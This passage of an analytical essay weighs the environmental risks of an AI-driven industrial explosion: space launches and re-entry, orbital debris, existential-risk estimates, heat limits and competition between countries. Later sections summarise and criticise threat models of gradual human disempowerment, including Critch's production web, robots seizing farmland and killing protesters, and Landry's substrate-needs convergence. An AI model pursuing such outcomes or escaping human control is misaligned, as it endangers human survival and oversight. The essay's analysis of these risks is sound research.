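*Space Sustainability* (2026) attributes less than 0.1 per cent of ozone depletion to launches, but that estimate dates from 2013. Satellite launch rates have risen tenfold in the past decade (AIRL Working Group, *The Atmospheric Impacts of Re-entry and Launch (AIRL)*, 2026). The damage has probably risen more slowly, because solid fuels appear to harm ozone most (Stanley, *Rocket Launches and Reentries Harm Earth’s Ozone Layer*, 2026) and SpaceX's rockets burn liquid fuel. In Barker's model, launches for large satellite networks account for only 10 per cent of the ozone loss from all launches.

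Re-entry could matter more. Operators dispose of old satellites by letting them burn up in the atmosphere, which turns their aluminium into tiny particles of aluminium oxide. Van Berkel describes a simulation by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in which 10,000 tonnes a year re-entered. The particles gathered at middle and high latitudes, 10 to 30 kilometres up, and changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by about 1.5°C. These changes made the spring ozone hole less severe. But aluminium oxide can also help destroy ozone chemically, so the overall effect is uncertain.

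Replacing one gigawatt of Turyshev's satellites every five years would burn up nearly as much mass as the simulation assumed. Musk's lighter satellites would reach that amount at five gigawatts, and his plan to launch a million tonnes of satellites a year would eventually burn up a hundred times the simulated amount. Nobody can reliably extend the simulation that far. The AIRL scientists say the distribution and chemistry of the particles remain poorly understood, and ask for 6 to 8 million euros to start measuring them. Launching one gigawatt of satellites would cost about $2 billion, even at the hoped-for price of $200 per kilogram.

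The FCC did not require those measurements first. It called concerns about burning satellites "speculative and not supported in the record" and said launch emissions were outside its remit. Waiting for proof is risky because the satellites already in orbit would still have to come down even if scientists later found a problem.

### Collisions in orbit

A million satellites would be more than fifty times the number now in orbit. They move at several kilometres per second, so even small fragments can destroy them. In the worst case, called Kessler syndrome, each collision produces debris that causes more collisions until whole orbits become unusable.

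*FCC Approves Musk's Plan For 1 Million Satellites* (Carpineti) reports a prediction by Hugh Lewis, a debris expert at the University of Birmingham, that Starmind would have to manoeuvre to avoid a collision every 0.03 seconds. That is about three manoeuvres a day for each satellite. With a five-year lifetime, 200,000 satellites would need replacing each year, and if only 1 per cent of those failed, 2,000 more would become uncontrollable each year. Air resistance clears debris at 500 kilometres within years, but debris at 1,000 kilometres, the top of Starmind's range, can remain for centuries.

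Orbital debris would not directly affect any planetary boundary, but it could destroy the satellites that scientists use to monitor forests, ice and the atmosphere. It could also destroy orbital data centres. Their computing would then have to move back to Earth, where the power stations needed to power it might not exist.

### What would remain on Earth

Computing in orbit would still need metals from mines and chips from factories that use pure water and persistent chemicals. It would not greatly reduce the number of solar panels needed. In Turyshev's example, a panel in orbit delivers about 180 watts per square metre. Over a five-year life, it would deliver slightly less energy than a panel of the same size on the ground that yielded 40 watts per square metre for 25 years. Recyclers could recover nothing from a satellite that burned up, so the metals to replace it would have to come from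 new ore.

Moving data centres to orbit has a clearer benefit for water use. At de Vries-Gao's average for American sites, supplying a gigawatt on the ground consumes about 150 billion litres over five years. Universe Monitor's *Why AI’s environmental footprint won’t disappear into orbit* says that orbital data centres would have "a huge water footprint" because launch pads need water to protect them from heat. But a Starship launch uses roughly 1.5 million litres, so even 245 launches would use under 400 million.

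### Could the move come soon enough?

SpaceX's licence requires 100,000 satellites by late 2035, with at most 25 gigawatts of power. The IEA's cases for that year imply that data centres will use an average of 80 to more than 190 gigawatts. If SpaceX only just met its deadlines, most of the growth would still happen on the ground.

Musk has the far higher goal of launching 100 gigawatts a year, which would keep 500 gigawatts in orbit given the five-year lifetime. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) suggests that the world's AI demand could eventually approach one terawatt, so 500 gigawatts could cover about half of it. Musk's longer-term goal is to launch one terawatt a year, which would keep five terawatts in orbit and require about 137 Starship launches a day.

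Moving five terawatts of energy use off Earth would considerably reduce the pressure on the planet if only computing grew, but it would hardly matter in an industrial explosion. Waste heat alone would reach the climate boundary's limit at 510 terawatts, and if energy use were doubling every year, moving five terawatts off Earth would delay that by about five days.

Heavy industry would therefore have to move too, and its products are much harder to bring back. A kilogram of steel in low orbit has about 30 megajoules of kinetic energy, which turns into heat as it comes down. Making that kilogram from ore on Earth takes about 20 megajoules. So importing steel from space could heat the planet more than producing it here, although some of the heat would escape from the upper atmosphere. The hot air around falling cargo would also form nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone.

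Factories in space would spare Earth mainly if their products stayed in space. They could avoid most launches by using metal from the Moon or asteroids, but nobody has built such a factory. Industry in space would also start far behind industry on Earth, which needs nine doublings to reach 10,000 terawatts. Starting from one gigawatt, industry in space would need about 23 doublings, and if both doubled at the same pace, it would have only about half a terawatt when industry on Earth reached 10,000.

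Factories on Earth could speed up the move by sending much of their output into space. Governments could also cap industry on Earth and let it expand only in space, which would protect the planet even if the move took decades. Without a cap, companies could build in both places, and industry in space would add to growth on Earth instead of replacing it.

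## How much environmental damage humanity could survive

Most of the growth in an industrial explosion would probably happen on Earth, before much industry could move into space, and people would have to live with the damage. Crossing a planetary boundary makes serious harm more likely, but several more things would have to go wrong before billions of people died, civilisation collapsed or humanity died out. Writers who disagree about whether environmental collapse is an existential risk often have different outcomes in mind.

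### From a crossed boundary to extinction

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposes working definitions for several levels of disaster. The table adapts them and adds what else would have to go wrong.

| Outcome | Meaning | What else has to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed boundary | A control variable passes its limit | Nothing; this has happened for seven of the nine boundaries |
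| Mass death | At least 10 per cent of people die (about 830 million today) and systems such as food supply break down | Food, water or health care fails faster than stores, trade and aid can make up the loss |
| Collapse of civilisation | States break apart and lose much of their wealth, quickly and for a long time | Failures spread to nearly every country, and no country can help the others rebuild |
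| Extinction | Everyone dies | Every group of survivors dies out, including those on remote islands |

Kemp and colleagues also set a higher threshold for a global catastrophe, the loss of 25 per cent of the world's population. They call both this threshold and their lower one partly arbitrary, but humanity has lost around 10 per cent of its population before and never 25 per cent. Single regions have lost more, as when the Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in the fourteenth century. Most of Europe's states survived it. A collapse would count as an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never recovered.

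Baum and Handoh (2014), in *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms*, tried to connect the environmental outcomes to the human ones. They gave humanity a threshold of its own, separate from nature's, and treated the crossing of either as a matter of probability. In its simplest form, their approach implies:

*risk to humanity = chance of crossing nature's threshold × chance that this pushes people past theirs*

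The size of an overshoot is a poor guide to the danger for people. Phosphorus use, for example, is nearly three times its limit, one of the largest overshoots of any boundary. Fertiliser that washes into the sea feeds algae, and when the algae rot, they use up the oxygen in the water. In the worst case, most ocean life would die. But Baum (2014), in *Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk*, thinks civilisation might manage even without seafood, and that such an event is probably thousands of years away.

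### Which boundaries threaten people most

In *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, Kareiva and Carranza (2018) assessed each planetary boundary. They judged that land use, biodiversity loss, nitrogen, phosphorus, haze and chemical pollution are unlikely to pose existential risks, and noted that the ozone layer is recovering. They concluded that climate change, freshwater and ocean acidification do, because they affect food and water and can worsen one another.

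Delay is a large part of Kareiva and Carranza's argument. The London smog of 1952 killed about 12,000 people, and Britain soon passed pollution controls. The harm from carbon dioxide arrives decades after the emissions, so governments have less reason to act quickly. Meanwhile, warming causes soils and forests to release more carbon. They also worry about stresses that coincide. In 2017, heavy rain after a long drought damaged the spillways of California's Oroville Dam, and about 190,000 people had to leave their homes.

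That evacuation shows how stresses combine, but it came nowhere near ending civilisation. Kareiva and Carranza use "existential" for anything that would end civilisation as we know it, even in a single region, so their conclusion is much weaker than it sounds. Their case for acidification also relies on the mistaken claim that nearly 20 per cent of the world's protein comes from the oceans. According to the United Nations report they cite, fish provided about 17 per cent of animal protein and under 7 per cent of all protein.

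They expect governments to act on pollution because toxic effects appear quickly and countries clean up as they get richer. But people took decades to discover how widely the persistent chemical PFOS had spread, and such a delay would do far more damage in a fast-growing economy.

### Famine, spreading failures and war

Famine is the most direct route from environmental damage to mass death. Kemp and colleagues report that the yearly chance of the top four maize regions losing more than 10 per cent of their production rises from 7 per cent at 2°C of warming to 86 per cent at 4°C. They say these regions grow 87 per cent of the world's maize, but the 2018 study they cite covers the four largest exporters, which supply 87 per cent of exports. That study calculated the chance of all four having such losses in the same year, and assumed that breeders don't develop more heat-tolerant maize.

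Such a year would badly hurt countries that import grain. It wouldn't have to cause a global famine, because farmers feed roughly a third of cereals to animals, and people could eat much of that grain instead. Political decisions would matter as much as the size of the harvest. In 2008 the price of rice roughly tripled within months, mainly because governments restricted exports and importers panicked.

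John Halstead is more optimistic about food. His 2022 review *Climate change and longtermism*, written for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, cites projections in which the average person eats more than today even at 4°C of warming, because farming keeps improving. Both findings could be right, because average supply could rise while bad years became more frequent and affected more countries at once.

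Kemp and colleagues worry most about failures that spread from one system to another, as happened in the financial crisis of 2007–08. Expensive food might bring down a weak government, and the civil war that followed might close a port that other countries relied on. Halstead reports that conflict researchers think climate has so far been a much weaker cause of civil war than poverty or weak government, though they disagree about the future. He thinks climate change could most plausibly cause a war between states if failed harvests led to a civil war that drew in a neighbour. He considers this more likely between India and Pakistan than between the United States and Russia.

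In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp (2023) imagines how these dangers might combine. By 2075, AI's energy use has helped push warming to 4°C, and NATO starts cooling the planet with reflective particles. Growing international tension leads to nuclear war, which also stops the particle releases. After the nuclear winter, the world warms by 4.5°C within decades. The survivors face new animal diseases and a modified smallpox virus from an abandoned laboratory. They can't rebuild industry because the easily mined fuel is gone, and the last human dies in New Zealand.

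This sequence has at least six steps. If each had a one in ten chance of following from the step before, the chance of the whole sequence would be one in a million. The total risk would be higher, since many other sequences could end the same way and some steps may be more likely than one in ten. But in Kemp's scenario, nuclear war and disease cause most of the deaths, while environmental damage helps start the war and makes recovery harder. He concludes that nobody knows whether ecological breakdown could lead to extinction, and that no single hazard is likely to cause it directly.

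### Putting numbers on the risk

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates of existential risk in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (2022). He also gave 1 in 1,000 for other environmental damage. According to a comment on the forum post *Climate change problem profile*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours guessed that climate change adds at most about 1 in 1,000 to existential risk by worsening other risks.

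| Source | Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Climate change | 1 in 1,000 in the next 100 years |
| Ord | Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 in the next 100 years |
| Ord | AI | 1 in 10 in the next 100 years |
| Halstead | Climate change directly (extinction only) | at most about 1 in 100,000, ever |
| Halstead | Climate change indirectly, mainly through war | about 1 in 100,000, and hard to get above 1 in 1,000 |
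| 80,000 Hours | Climate change indirectly | at most about 1 in 1,000 |

These estimates are not independent. The Bulletin reports that Ord based his climate figure partly on unpublished work by Halstead, whose own best guess two years later was far lower.

Halstead's low figure for direct extinction depends on how much fossil fuel people could burn, which he puts at 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon. Burning all of it would most likely warm the world by 7°C, with a one in six chance of more than 9.5°C. A runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans boil away, would need at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which he considers out of reach. He also points out that Earth has several times been 17°C warmer than now without losing all its life.

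The worst surprise Halstead discusses is the loss of low clouds over the ocean, which in some models break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,200 parts per million. This would add 8°C, perhaps within years, to the 5°C of warming that would already have happened by then. Halstead thinks hundreds of millions of people could die, but he finds it hard to see how emissions could now rise enough to cause this.

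Kemp objects that Ord asked whether climate change could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, rather than whether people would die out. He also calls Ord's figure largely baseless, because even the best forecasters do badly at predicting events more than a year away. Both criticisms are fair, but they don't show that the risk is higher than Ord thought. People could die out on a habitable planet, but habitable regions would make it much less likely that every group would die. The estimates are best read as rough judgements that climate change is a much smaller extinction risk than AI.

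### How few species people need

EcoResilience Initiative's *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* rejects the broader fear that damage to nature could end humanity. The Initiative, which looks for ways to protect biodiversity, argues that people could survive losing most of it. It estimated how many species each natural service, such as pollination, requires and multiplied by the number of habitat types on Earth. The result was 5,000 to 100,000 species, or at most about 1 per cent of the total. At current extinction rates, losing the rest would take thousands of years.

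That number assumes people could choose which species survived. In practice, useful species would die out too, and an insect can avoid extinction while becoming too rare to pollinate crops. The Initiative also admits that it left out some services and the species that support others. Still, the margin is large. Kemp cites a study suggesting that 5.2°C of warming would probably cause a mass extinction, which usually means the loss of about three-quarters of species. By the Initiative's figures, about 2 million species would remain, twenty times its highest estimate of the number needed.

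The Initiative also looked for ecological collapses that had spread to neighbouring ecosystems. It found six documented cases of severe collapse, none of which had spread. Land devastated by volcanoes or by Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed over Vietnam, tended to recover in 40 to 80 years. The Netherlands has kept perhaps 15 per cent of its original biodiversity but is one of the richest countries in Europe.

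This is weak evidence about damage to the whole planet. Seeds and animals could return to the devastated land from healthy land nearby, and the Netherlands can buy food and timber from abroad. Neither would be possible if every region were in the same condition. The Initiative also considers only collapses that spread through nature, whereas Kemp and colleagues are at least as worried about collapses that spread through markets and governments.

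Its argument about resources is stronger. The Initiative estimates that phosphorus supplies will last about 1,000 years. Farmers can restore poor soil, and countries can desalinate seawater. If plants and plankton stopped making oxygen, the air would still hold enough for hundreds of thousands of years. Shortages might make life much more expensive for the poor, but they would be very unlikely to end humanity.

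### How much heat the body can stand

However rich people become, their bodies will still need to stay near 37°C. The body constantly produces heat and has to lose it through the skin, mostly by sweating when the air is hot. Scientists measure the limit of survivable heat with wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that air can reach when water evaporates into it. Humid heat has a higher wet-bulb temperature than dry heat at the same air temperature, and it is more dangerous because sweat evaporates more slowly.

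In 2010, Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed that a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C would kill anyone exposed to it for about six hours. The body's core can lose heat through the skin only if the skin stays at about 35°C or cooler, and at that wet-bulb temperature even a naked person in the shade, soaked in water, would overheat. They calculated that some regions would start to pass this limit at about 7°C of global warming, and that at 11 to 12°C most of the world's people would live in such regions. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* reports that, in later models, the Persian Gulf and South Asia could occasionally pass the limit at 3 to 4°C of warming.

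Experiments have since lowered the estimated limit. *Greatly enhanced risk to humans* (Vecellio, Kong and colleagues, 2023) uses laboratory tests in which young, healthy people began to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6°C in humid air, and at lower wet-bulb temperatures in hotter, drier air. It then counts the hours each year that people would spend above the limit. The table gives these totals in billions of person-hours, where one person-hour is one person spending one hour above the limit.

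| Global warming | Above the 35°C limit | Above the measured limit | Regions that start to pass the measured limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.009 | 44 | Indus valley and parts of the Middle East, briefly |
| 2°C | 0.02 | 86 | Eastern China and sub-Saharan Africa, briefly |
| 3°C | 0.8 | 350 | Parts of the Americas, including the US Midwest |
| 4°C | 5.6 | 1,080 | Northern and central Australia |

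At 4°C of warming, about 2.7 billion people would spend the equivalent of at least a week of eight-hour days above the measured limit each year, and 364 million would spend three months. In Al Hudaydah, a port in Yemen, people would face about 2,400 such hours a year.

Other studies also put the limit below 35°C, though they disagree about how far below. EHN's *New research finds humans may overheat faster than we thought* describes a nine-hour trial in which volunteers reached their limit at wet-bulb temperatures between 26 and 31°C. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* calculates limits of about 26 to 34°C for young adults and 22 to 34°C for older ones. A model by Xu, Rioux and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*, gives air temperatures of 34°C at 95 per cent humidity and 50°C at 5 per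 cent, which correspond to wet-bulb temperatures of roughly 33 and 21°C. The wet-bulb limit therefore varies with conditions, and it is lower in very hot, dry air because people can't sweat fast enough to keep cool.

None of these limits marks the point at which everyone in a region dies. When conditions exceed the measured limit, people start to overheat, but the danger of heatstroke builds over hours, so spending part of the day in a cool room could save them. But air conditioning needs electricity. Kareiva and Carranza describe how air conditioners and irrigation pumps overloaded India's grid during a heatwave in 2012, and more than 600 million people lost power. Heat also kills vulnerable people well below the limits. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that wet-bulb temperatures stayed under 28°C in the deadly European heatwave of 2003.

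Heat could cause mass death at 3 or 4°C of warming if power failed across a crowded region. To cause extinction directly, heat would have to become lethal everywhere, including in cool places such as Patagonia and the Tibetan plateau. That would probably take far more warming than fossil fuels could cause.

### Ten or a thousand times as much industry

Halstead and the EcoResilience Initiative base their reassuring conclusions on an economy similar to today's. The table shows how some of their safety margins would change if environmental pressure rose in proportion to industrial activity. The species row assumes that 0.01 per cent of species now die out each year, and the last row assumes that all energy comes from fuels.

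| Quantity | Today's activity | Ten times | A thousand times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to burn all recoverable fossil fuels | 100–290 years | 10–29 years | 5–15 weeks |
| Time until half of species are extinct | 6,900 years | 690 years | 7 years |
| Time until phosphorus supplies run out | 1,000 years | 100 years | 1 year |
| Eventual warming from waste heat | 0.03°C | 0.3°C | about 30°C |

Proportional growth is a crude assumption. People wouldn't eat a thousand times as much, so phosphorus would last longer than the table suggests. Extinctions depend mostly on how much habitat industry takes, which could grow more slowly than output until little land was left.

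A tenfold expansion would not necessarily make human extinction more likely. If people shared in the growth, most could afford air conditioning, desalinated water and food grown indoors. Halstead is optimistic partly because he expects incomes to rise, and faster growth would strengthen that part of his case. But faster growth could weaken his case about emissions. He doubts that people will burn all the recoverable fossil fuel, because this would require both much better ways of extracting coal and slow progress in clean energy. AI-directed machines might make coal easier to extract, though they might improve solar power even more. Kemp cites a study in which ordinary growth of about 2.1 per cent a year led to a more than 35 per cent chance that emissions would exceed the highest scenario climate scientists commonly use. The study predates much of the recent fall in the price of renewable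 energy.

Halstead's main argument fails at a thousand times today's activity, because the supply of fossil fuels would no longer limit warming. Waste heat alone could cause several times as much warming as burning all the fossil fuels. Carbon dioxide could also come from rock. Cement makers release about 1.6 billion tonnes of it a year from the limestone they heat, not counting the fuel they burn. Making a thousand times as much cement would release 1.6 trillion tonnes a year, enough to warm the planet by about 0.7°C each year. If land and sea absorbed half of those emissions, the concentration in the air would pass Halstead's threshold of 3,000 parts per million in about 25 years.

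Machines might build with other materials or capture the carbon dioxide, so this is not a forecast. But Halstead treats 3,000 parts per million as physically out of reach, while an industry that large could either reach or avoid it. Low estimates of extinction risk from climate change therefore offer little reassurance about growth on that scale.

### How environmental stress could raise other risks

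Environmental damage too mild to kill everyone could still make other catastrophes more likely. Ord estimates the existential risk from AI at 10 per cent and from climate change at 0.1 per cent. If droughts and migration raised the AI risk from 10 to 10.1 per cent, the increase would equal his whole estimate for climate change. Nobody has measured such an effect, but it is plausible. A government facing food riots has less attention and money for inspecting AI systems, and may be more willing to accept a risky system that promises to help.

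The damage a shock does depends heavily on the strength of institutions. Kemp gives the example of Caracol, a Maya city that had two similar droughts. It showed few signs of trouble during one, but the other came when the city was suffering from war and inequality, and coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. A single city can't prove the point, but the rice panic of 2008 is consistent with it, because government decisions did more damage than the weather.

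Future extreme heat would often affect countries with weak institutions. According to Kemp and colleagues, about 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, and about 2 billion would by 2070 if emissions and population growth were fairly high. Many of these places are in countries whose governments are already unstable, and some are in countries with nuclear weapons. Those governments could become stronger by then, especially if their economies grew quickly.

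Environmental damage could also do little harm until something else went wrong, which Kemp and colleagues call latent risk. The survivors of a nuclear war or a pandemic might be unable to cope with a hotter climate and poorer soil that a rich, peaceful world might manage. Halstead agrees that extreme warming would make it harder to recover from a collapse caused by something else.

He still thinks working on the other dangers directly would be better, for example by improving relations between nuclear powers, because they receive far less money and attention than climate change. That is a good reason to spend an extra dollar elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the environmental contribution is small. The two problems would also be harder to separate in an industrial explosion, because slower growth would both reduce the environmental damage and give people more time to make the AI systems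 running the factories safe.

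## Why competition might override environmental limits

Slower growth might make both problems easier to manage, but a company or country that slowed down alone could lose business to one that didn't. Environmental protection has always faced this difficulty, because polluters rarely pay for all the harm they cause. Economists call a cost that falls on other people an externality. If a smelter's smoke makes the neighbours ill, they pay the doctor, and the smelter can sell its metal for less than a competitor that cleans its smoke.

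### Two countries that share the same air

Suppose two similar countries each limit industrial pollution. Dropping the limit would save a country's industry $10 billion a year but cause $16 billion of damage, half of it in the other country. The table shows one country's yearly gain or loss, compared with both keeping their limits.

| | Other country keeps its limit | Other country drops its limit |
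|---|---|---|
| Keeps its limit | 0 | −$8 billion |
| Drops its limit | +$2 billion | −$6 billion |

Each country is $2 billion better off if it drops the environmental limit, whatever the other country does. But if both drop it, each loses $6 billion a year.

If all the damage stayed at home, a country that dropped its limit would save $10 billion but suffer $16 billion in damage, so it would keep the limit without any treaty. This helps explain why governments dealt with city smog long before carbon dioxide, which causes harm worldwide. A tax equal to the damage would also solve the problem, since no company would pay $16 billion to save $10 billion. But a government can't tax factories in another country. It can only charge for the pollution from making imported goods, as the European Union has begun to do for the carbon emitted in making steel and cement.

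Competitive pressure is often weaker in practice than in this example. Environmental rules add little to most manufacturers' costs, and companies also consider workers, customers and transport when choosing a location. But very fast growth would make a small disadvantage matter more. Suppose strict rules make a country's economy take 50 per cent longer to double. That might mean growing by 2 per cent a year instead of 3 in today's economy, or doubling every 18 months instead of every 12 in an industrial explosion. The table shows the share of the two countries' combined output that would come from the one without the rules.

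| Years | Growth of 3 and 2 per cent a year | Doubling every 12 and 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 51% | 67% |
| 6 | 51% | 80% |
| 9 | 52% | 89% |

At ordinary growth rates, the country without rules would take about 140 years to reach 80 per cent. In an industrial explosion, it would take six years, and the stricter country might fear for its security as well as its income.

### Why governments need healthy people

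Societies still limit pollution despite such races, partly because governments and companies depend on people. Sick workers produce less and pay less tax, and angry voters remove politicians. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence does more than deliberate action, such as voting or boycotts, to keep economies and states serving human interests. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP and payment for labour about 60 per cent. Most production therefore relies on people to do the work and buy the results.

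AI could remove that dependence even if no system rebelled. Companies that let AI make decisions quickly would outcompete those that waited for human approval. As AI replaced workers, income would shift from wages to the owners of machines. People might still live well on dividends or government payments while losing influence over what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people could no longer afford necessities even in a booming economy.

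Kulveit and colleagues base their argument for each of these steps on incentives that companies already face. They give weaker support for the claims that AI can replace nearly all human work and that governments would fail to share the proceeds. They expect the losses to reinforce one another, because companies that grew rich from AI could spend money to change laws and public opinion.

A machine economy would still need some environmental protection. Chip factories need very pure water, salt and sulphur corrode metal, and hot surroundings make machines harder to cool. But machines don't need fertile soil, fish or safe drinking water. An economy run for machines might therefore control pollution that damages equipment while ignoring the planetary boundaries that matter most for food.

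### The production web

In a 2021 forum post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, imagined how a machine economy might arise. In his story, companies adopt software that manages staff better than people do, and those that don't automate fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities start trading mainly with one another and with robot factories that can build almost anything. Critch calls this network the production web, and it eventually needs nothing from companies outside it. It still sells people cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that it harms them.

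In one version, governments demand reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then do the same or lose influence. By the time people agree that the companies are endangering them, they depend on the companies for basic needs, and shutting the network down would mean civil war. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out until nobody can survive.

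Critch supports the claim about competition with an argument. He tells the story three times, changing whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and how banks respond, to show that the same pressure could lead to the same result whoever takes each step. He describes the environmental ending in a single sentence, without arguing for it. Oxygen depletion is the least plausible part of that ending, because burning 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, the top of Halstead's range for recoverable fossil fuels, would use up only about 1 per cent of the oxygen in the air.

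Critch later used the term "industrial dehumanization" for the automation of one industry after another until machines can sustain an economy without people as workers or customers. In 2024 he estimated a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually give up control to AI and die out as a result, with the last deaths most likely between 2040 and 2050. He gave a separate 35 per cent chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level abilities, which left a 15 per cent chance of survival. By his figures, if humanity survived the early danger, it would have about a three in four chance of dying out later.

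The 50 per cent estimate covers deaths from war as well as from pollution and exhausted resources. It is a personal judgement, not a calculation. Critch expects some people to accept the replacement of humanity and to gain power by helping to bring it about. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he guesses that between 1 and 10 per cent of AI developers accept it. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that they could overcome everyone else's wish to survive.

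### Solar panels on farmland

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes one way AI could lead to everyone's death without anyone intending it. In this scenario, robots win legal rights, join the workforce as legal persons and become the world's main producers and consumers. Humans become a minority of voters. In more and more regions, landowners earn more by covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines than by growing food. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines also rises in some places. Machines kill people who protest violently, and most of the rest starve within a few years after the world abandons agriculture.

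Critch and Tsimerman narrate these events without arguing that they are likely, and say they are not inevitable. Their timetable, in which humanoid robots become commonplace from 2027, looks too fast. The story also depends on human lawmakers giving robots votes, and lawmakers could refuse.

A rough calculation shows how the farmland step could work. A hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes a year, worth around $800. A solar farm on the same hectare, producing as much per square metre as the Israeli desert farm, would generate about $37,000 worth of electricity a year at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Today panels cost money and demand for electricity is limited, so most farmland stays in use. If panels became almost free and machines bought all the power, farmers would keep growing wheat only if it earned as much as electricity. A hectare of wheat can feed about 14 people, so each would have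 to pay roughly $2,600 a year for grain, and well over three billion people now live on less than that.

Whether people starved would therefore depend on their incomes and on land law, as well as on machines' demand for electricity. Governments could ban solar farms on good soil or buy food for people who couldn't afford it. The scenario becomes dangerous when people have lost both their wages and their influence over governments, a loss that Kulveit and colleagues try to explain.

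### Would machines remake the Earth for themselves?

The philosopher Forrest Landry makes a much stronger claim. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of his work for general readers, concludes that any use of artificial general intelligence will eventually end all carbon-based life. The argument, which his supporters call substrate-needs convergence, concerns machines that can make and maintain everything they need. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, compares the pressures on these machines to evolution.

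Machines and their parts would vary, and those that lasted longer or spread faster would become more common, regardless of what their designers intended. Over time, the survivors would tend to be those that changed their surroundings to suit machines, and those conditions differ from the ones people need. For example, moist air corrodes metal, and some steps in chip making require temperatures that would kill anyone nearby.

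*The convergent dynamic we missed* contrasts Landry's argument with instrumental convergence, the better-known argument that an AI pursuing almost any goal would seek resources to achieve it. In Landry's argument, the machines don't have to plan anything, because selection would favour whatever helped them persist, including effects that no machine intended or represented.

Landry and his supporters argue for the environmental step, but their argument better supports the claim that competition tends to override environmental limits than the claim that preventing this is impossible. Selection needs variation. Computers can copy software with almost no errors by checking each copy, but designs would still vary because engineers or AI systems would keep changing them, and the designs that spread fastest might displace the others. However, people control selection in crops and livestock, and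 well-designed machines might detect and remove harmful variants. Supporters reply that this control would have to work almost everywhere, because a single group of machines that kept expanding could be enough to kill everyone. That is a serious difficulty, but it doesn't prove that control must fail. The argument also includes no timescale, so even a real tendency might take thousands of years to matter.

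### Owners, governments and AI advisers

People would presumably own the automated companies at first, and they would want food and breathable air. If each company's AI served its owners faithfully, it would have no reason to let them starve to raise production. Supporting everyone could also take a smaller share of the economy's energy as it grew. Meeting the ordinary needs of 10 billion people would take 24 terawatts, which is 12 per cent of a 200-terawatt economy but 0.24 per cent of a 10,000-terawatt one.

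Critch replies that companies which ignored human needs could gain a decisive lead early on, while meeting those needs was still expensive. He also expects boards to tell their AI managers to stop consulting them, because it slows the company down. Each board might want every company to slow down, but none would dare to do so alone. The AI systems would be following instructions, and the failure would be the companies' inability to agree.

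Keeping the planet habitable could also mean giving up much more output than feeding people would. Waste heat reaches the climate boundary's limit at 510 terawatts. To stay below that, a 10,000-terawatt economy that ran on fuels would have to shrink by about 95 per cent, unless people moved industry into space or found another way to remove the heat. A rival that ignored the limit would gain far more than one that only refused to feed people. The poorest half of humanity also owns only about 2 per cent of the world's wealth, so most people would depend on what the owners or governments chose to give them.

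Governments have often restrained industry successfully. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that combined emissions of six common air pollutants fell by 78 per cent between 1970 and 2020, while the American economy nearly quadrupled. But people were in charge then, as they were when governments acted to protect the ozone layer. The Americans who wanted cleaner air also supplied the labour, paid the taxes and elected the government. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits to have much less reason to represent its citizens.

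Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of that prediction. Kuwait and Qatar get most of their public revenue from oil and gas and give their citizens generous benefits, but their ruling families keep most of the power. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Citizens may therefore keep their influence if strong institutions are in place before the money arrives. In all three countries, however, officials, police and soldiers are still people who need a habitable environment themselves.

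Trustworthy AI advisers could warn people before the damage became irreversible. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) suggests that warnings may not be enough, citing climate change as an example. Governments know they need to stop burning fossil fuels, but economic interests and politics get in the way. Extinction would differ because it would also kill the people who profited from the growth. Convincing evidence of that danger would give rival companies and countries a strong reason to agree on limits, and AI could help them check that everyone complied. The advice would be much less useful if each year's damage looked tolerable or if people no longer controlled the machines.

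The process might also break down before people lose control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes, unrest or a collapse in consumer spending, any of which might interrupt investment in AI. People could use the delay to set rules, though a country in crisis might be more willing to take risks for growth.

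### The Texas pause on data centres

Texas recently tested whether a government can slow AI construction while people are firmly in charge. The state had spent about a decade attracting companies with tax breaks and light regulation. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that by July 2026, large electricity users had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of demand to the state's main grid, more than five times its record peak of 91 gigawatts. Data centres accounted for about 90 per cent of the requested demand. Their share is nearly eight times the average power that all the world's data centres used in 2025, so many of the projects will probably never be built.

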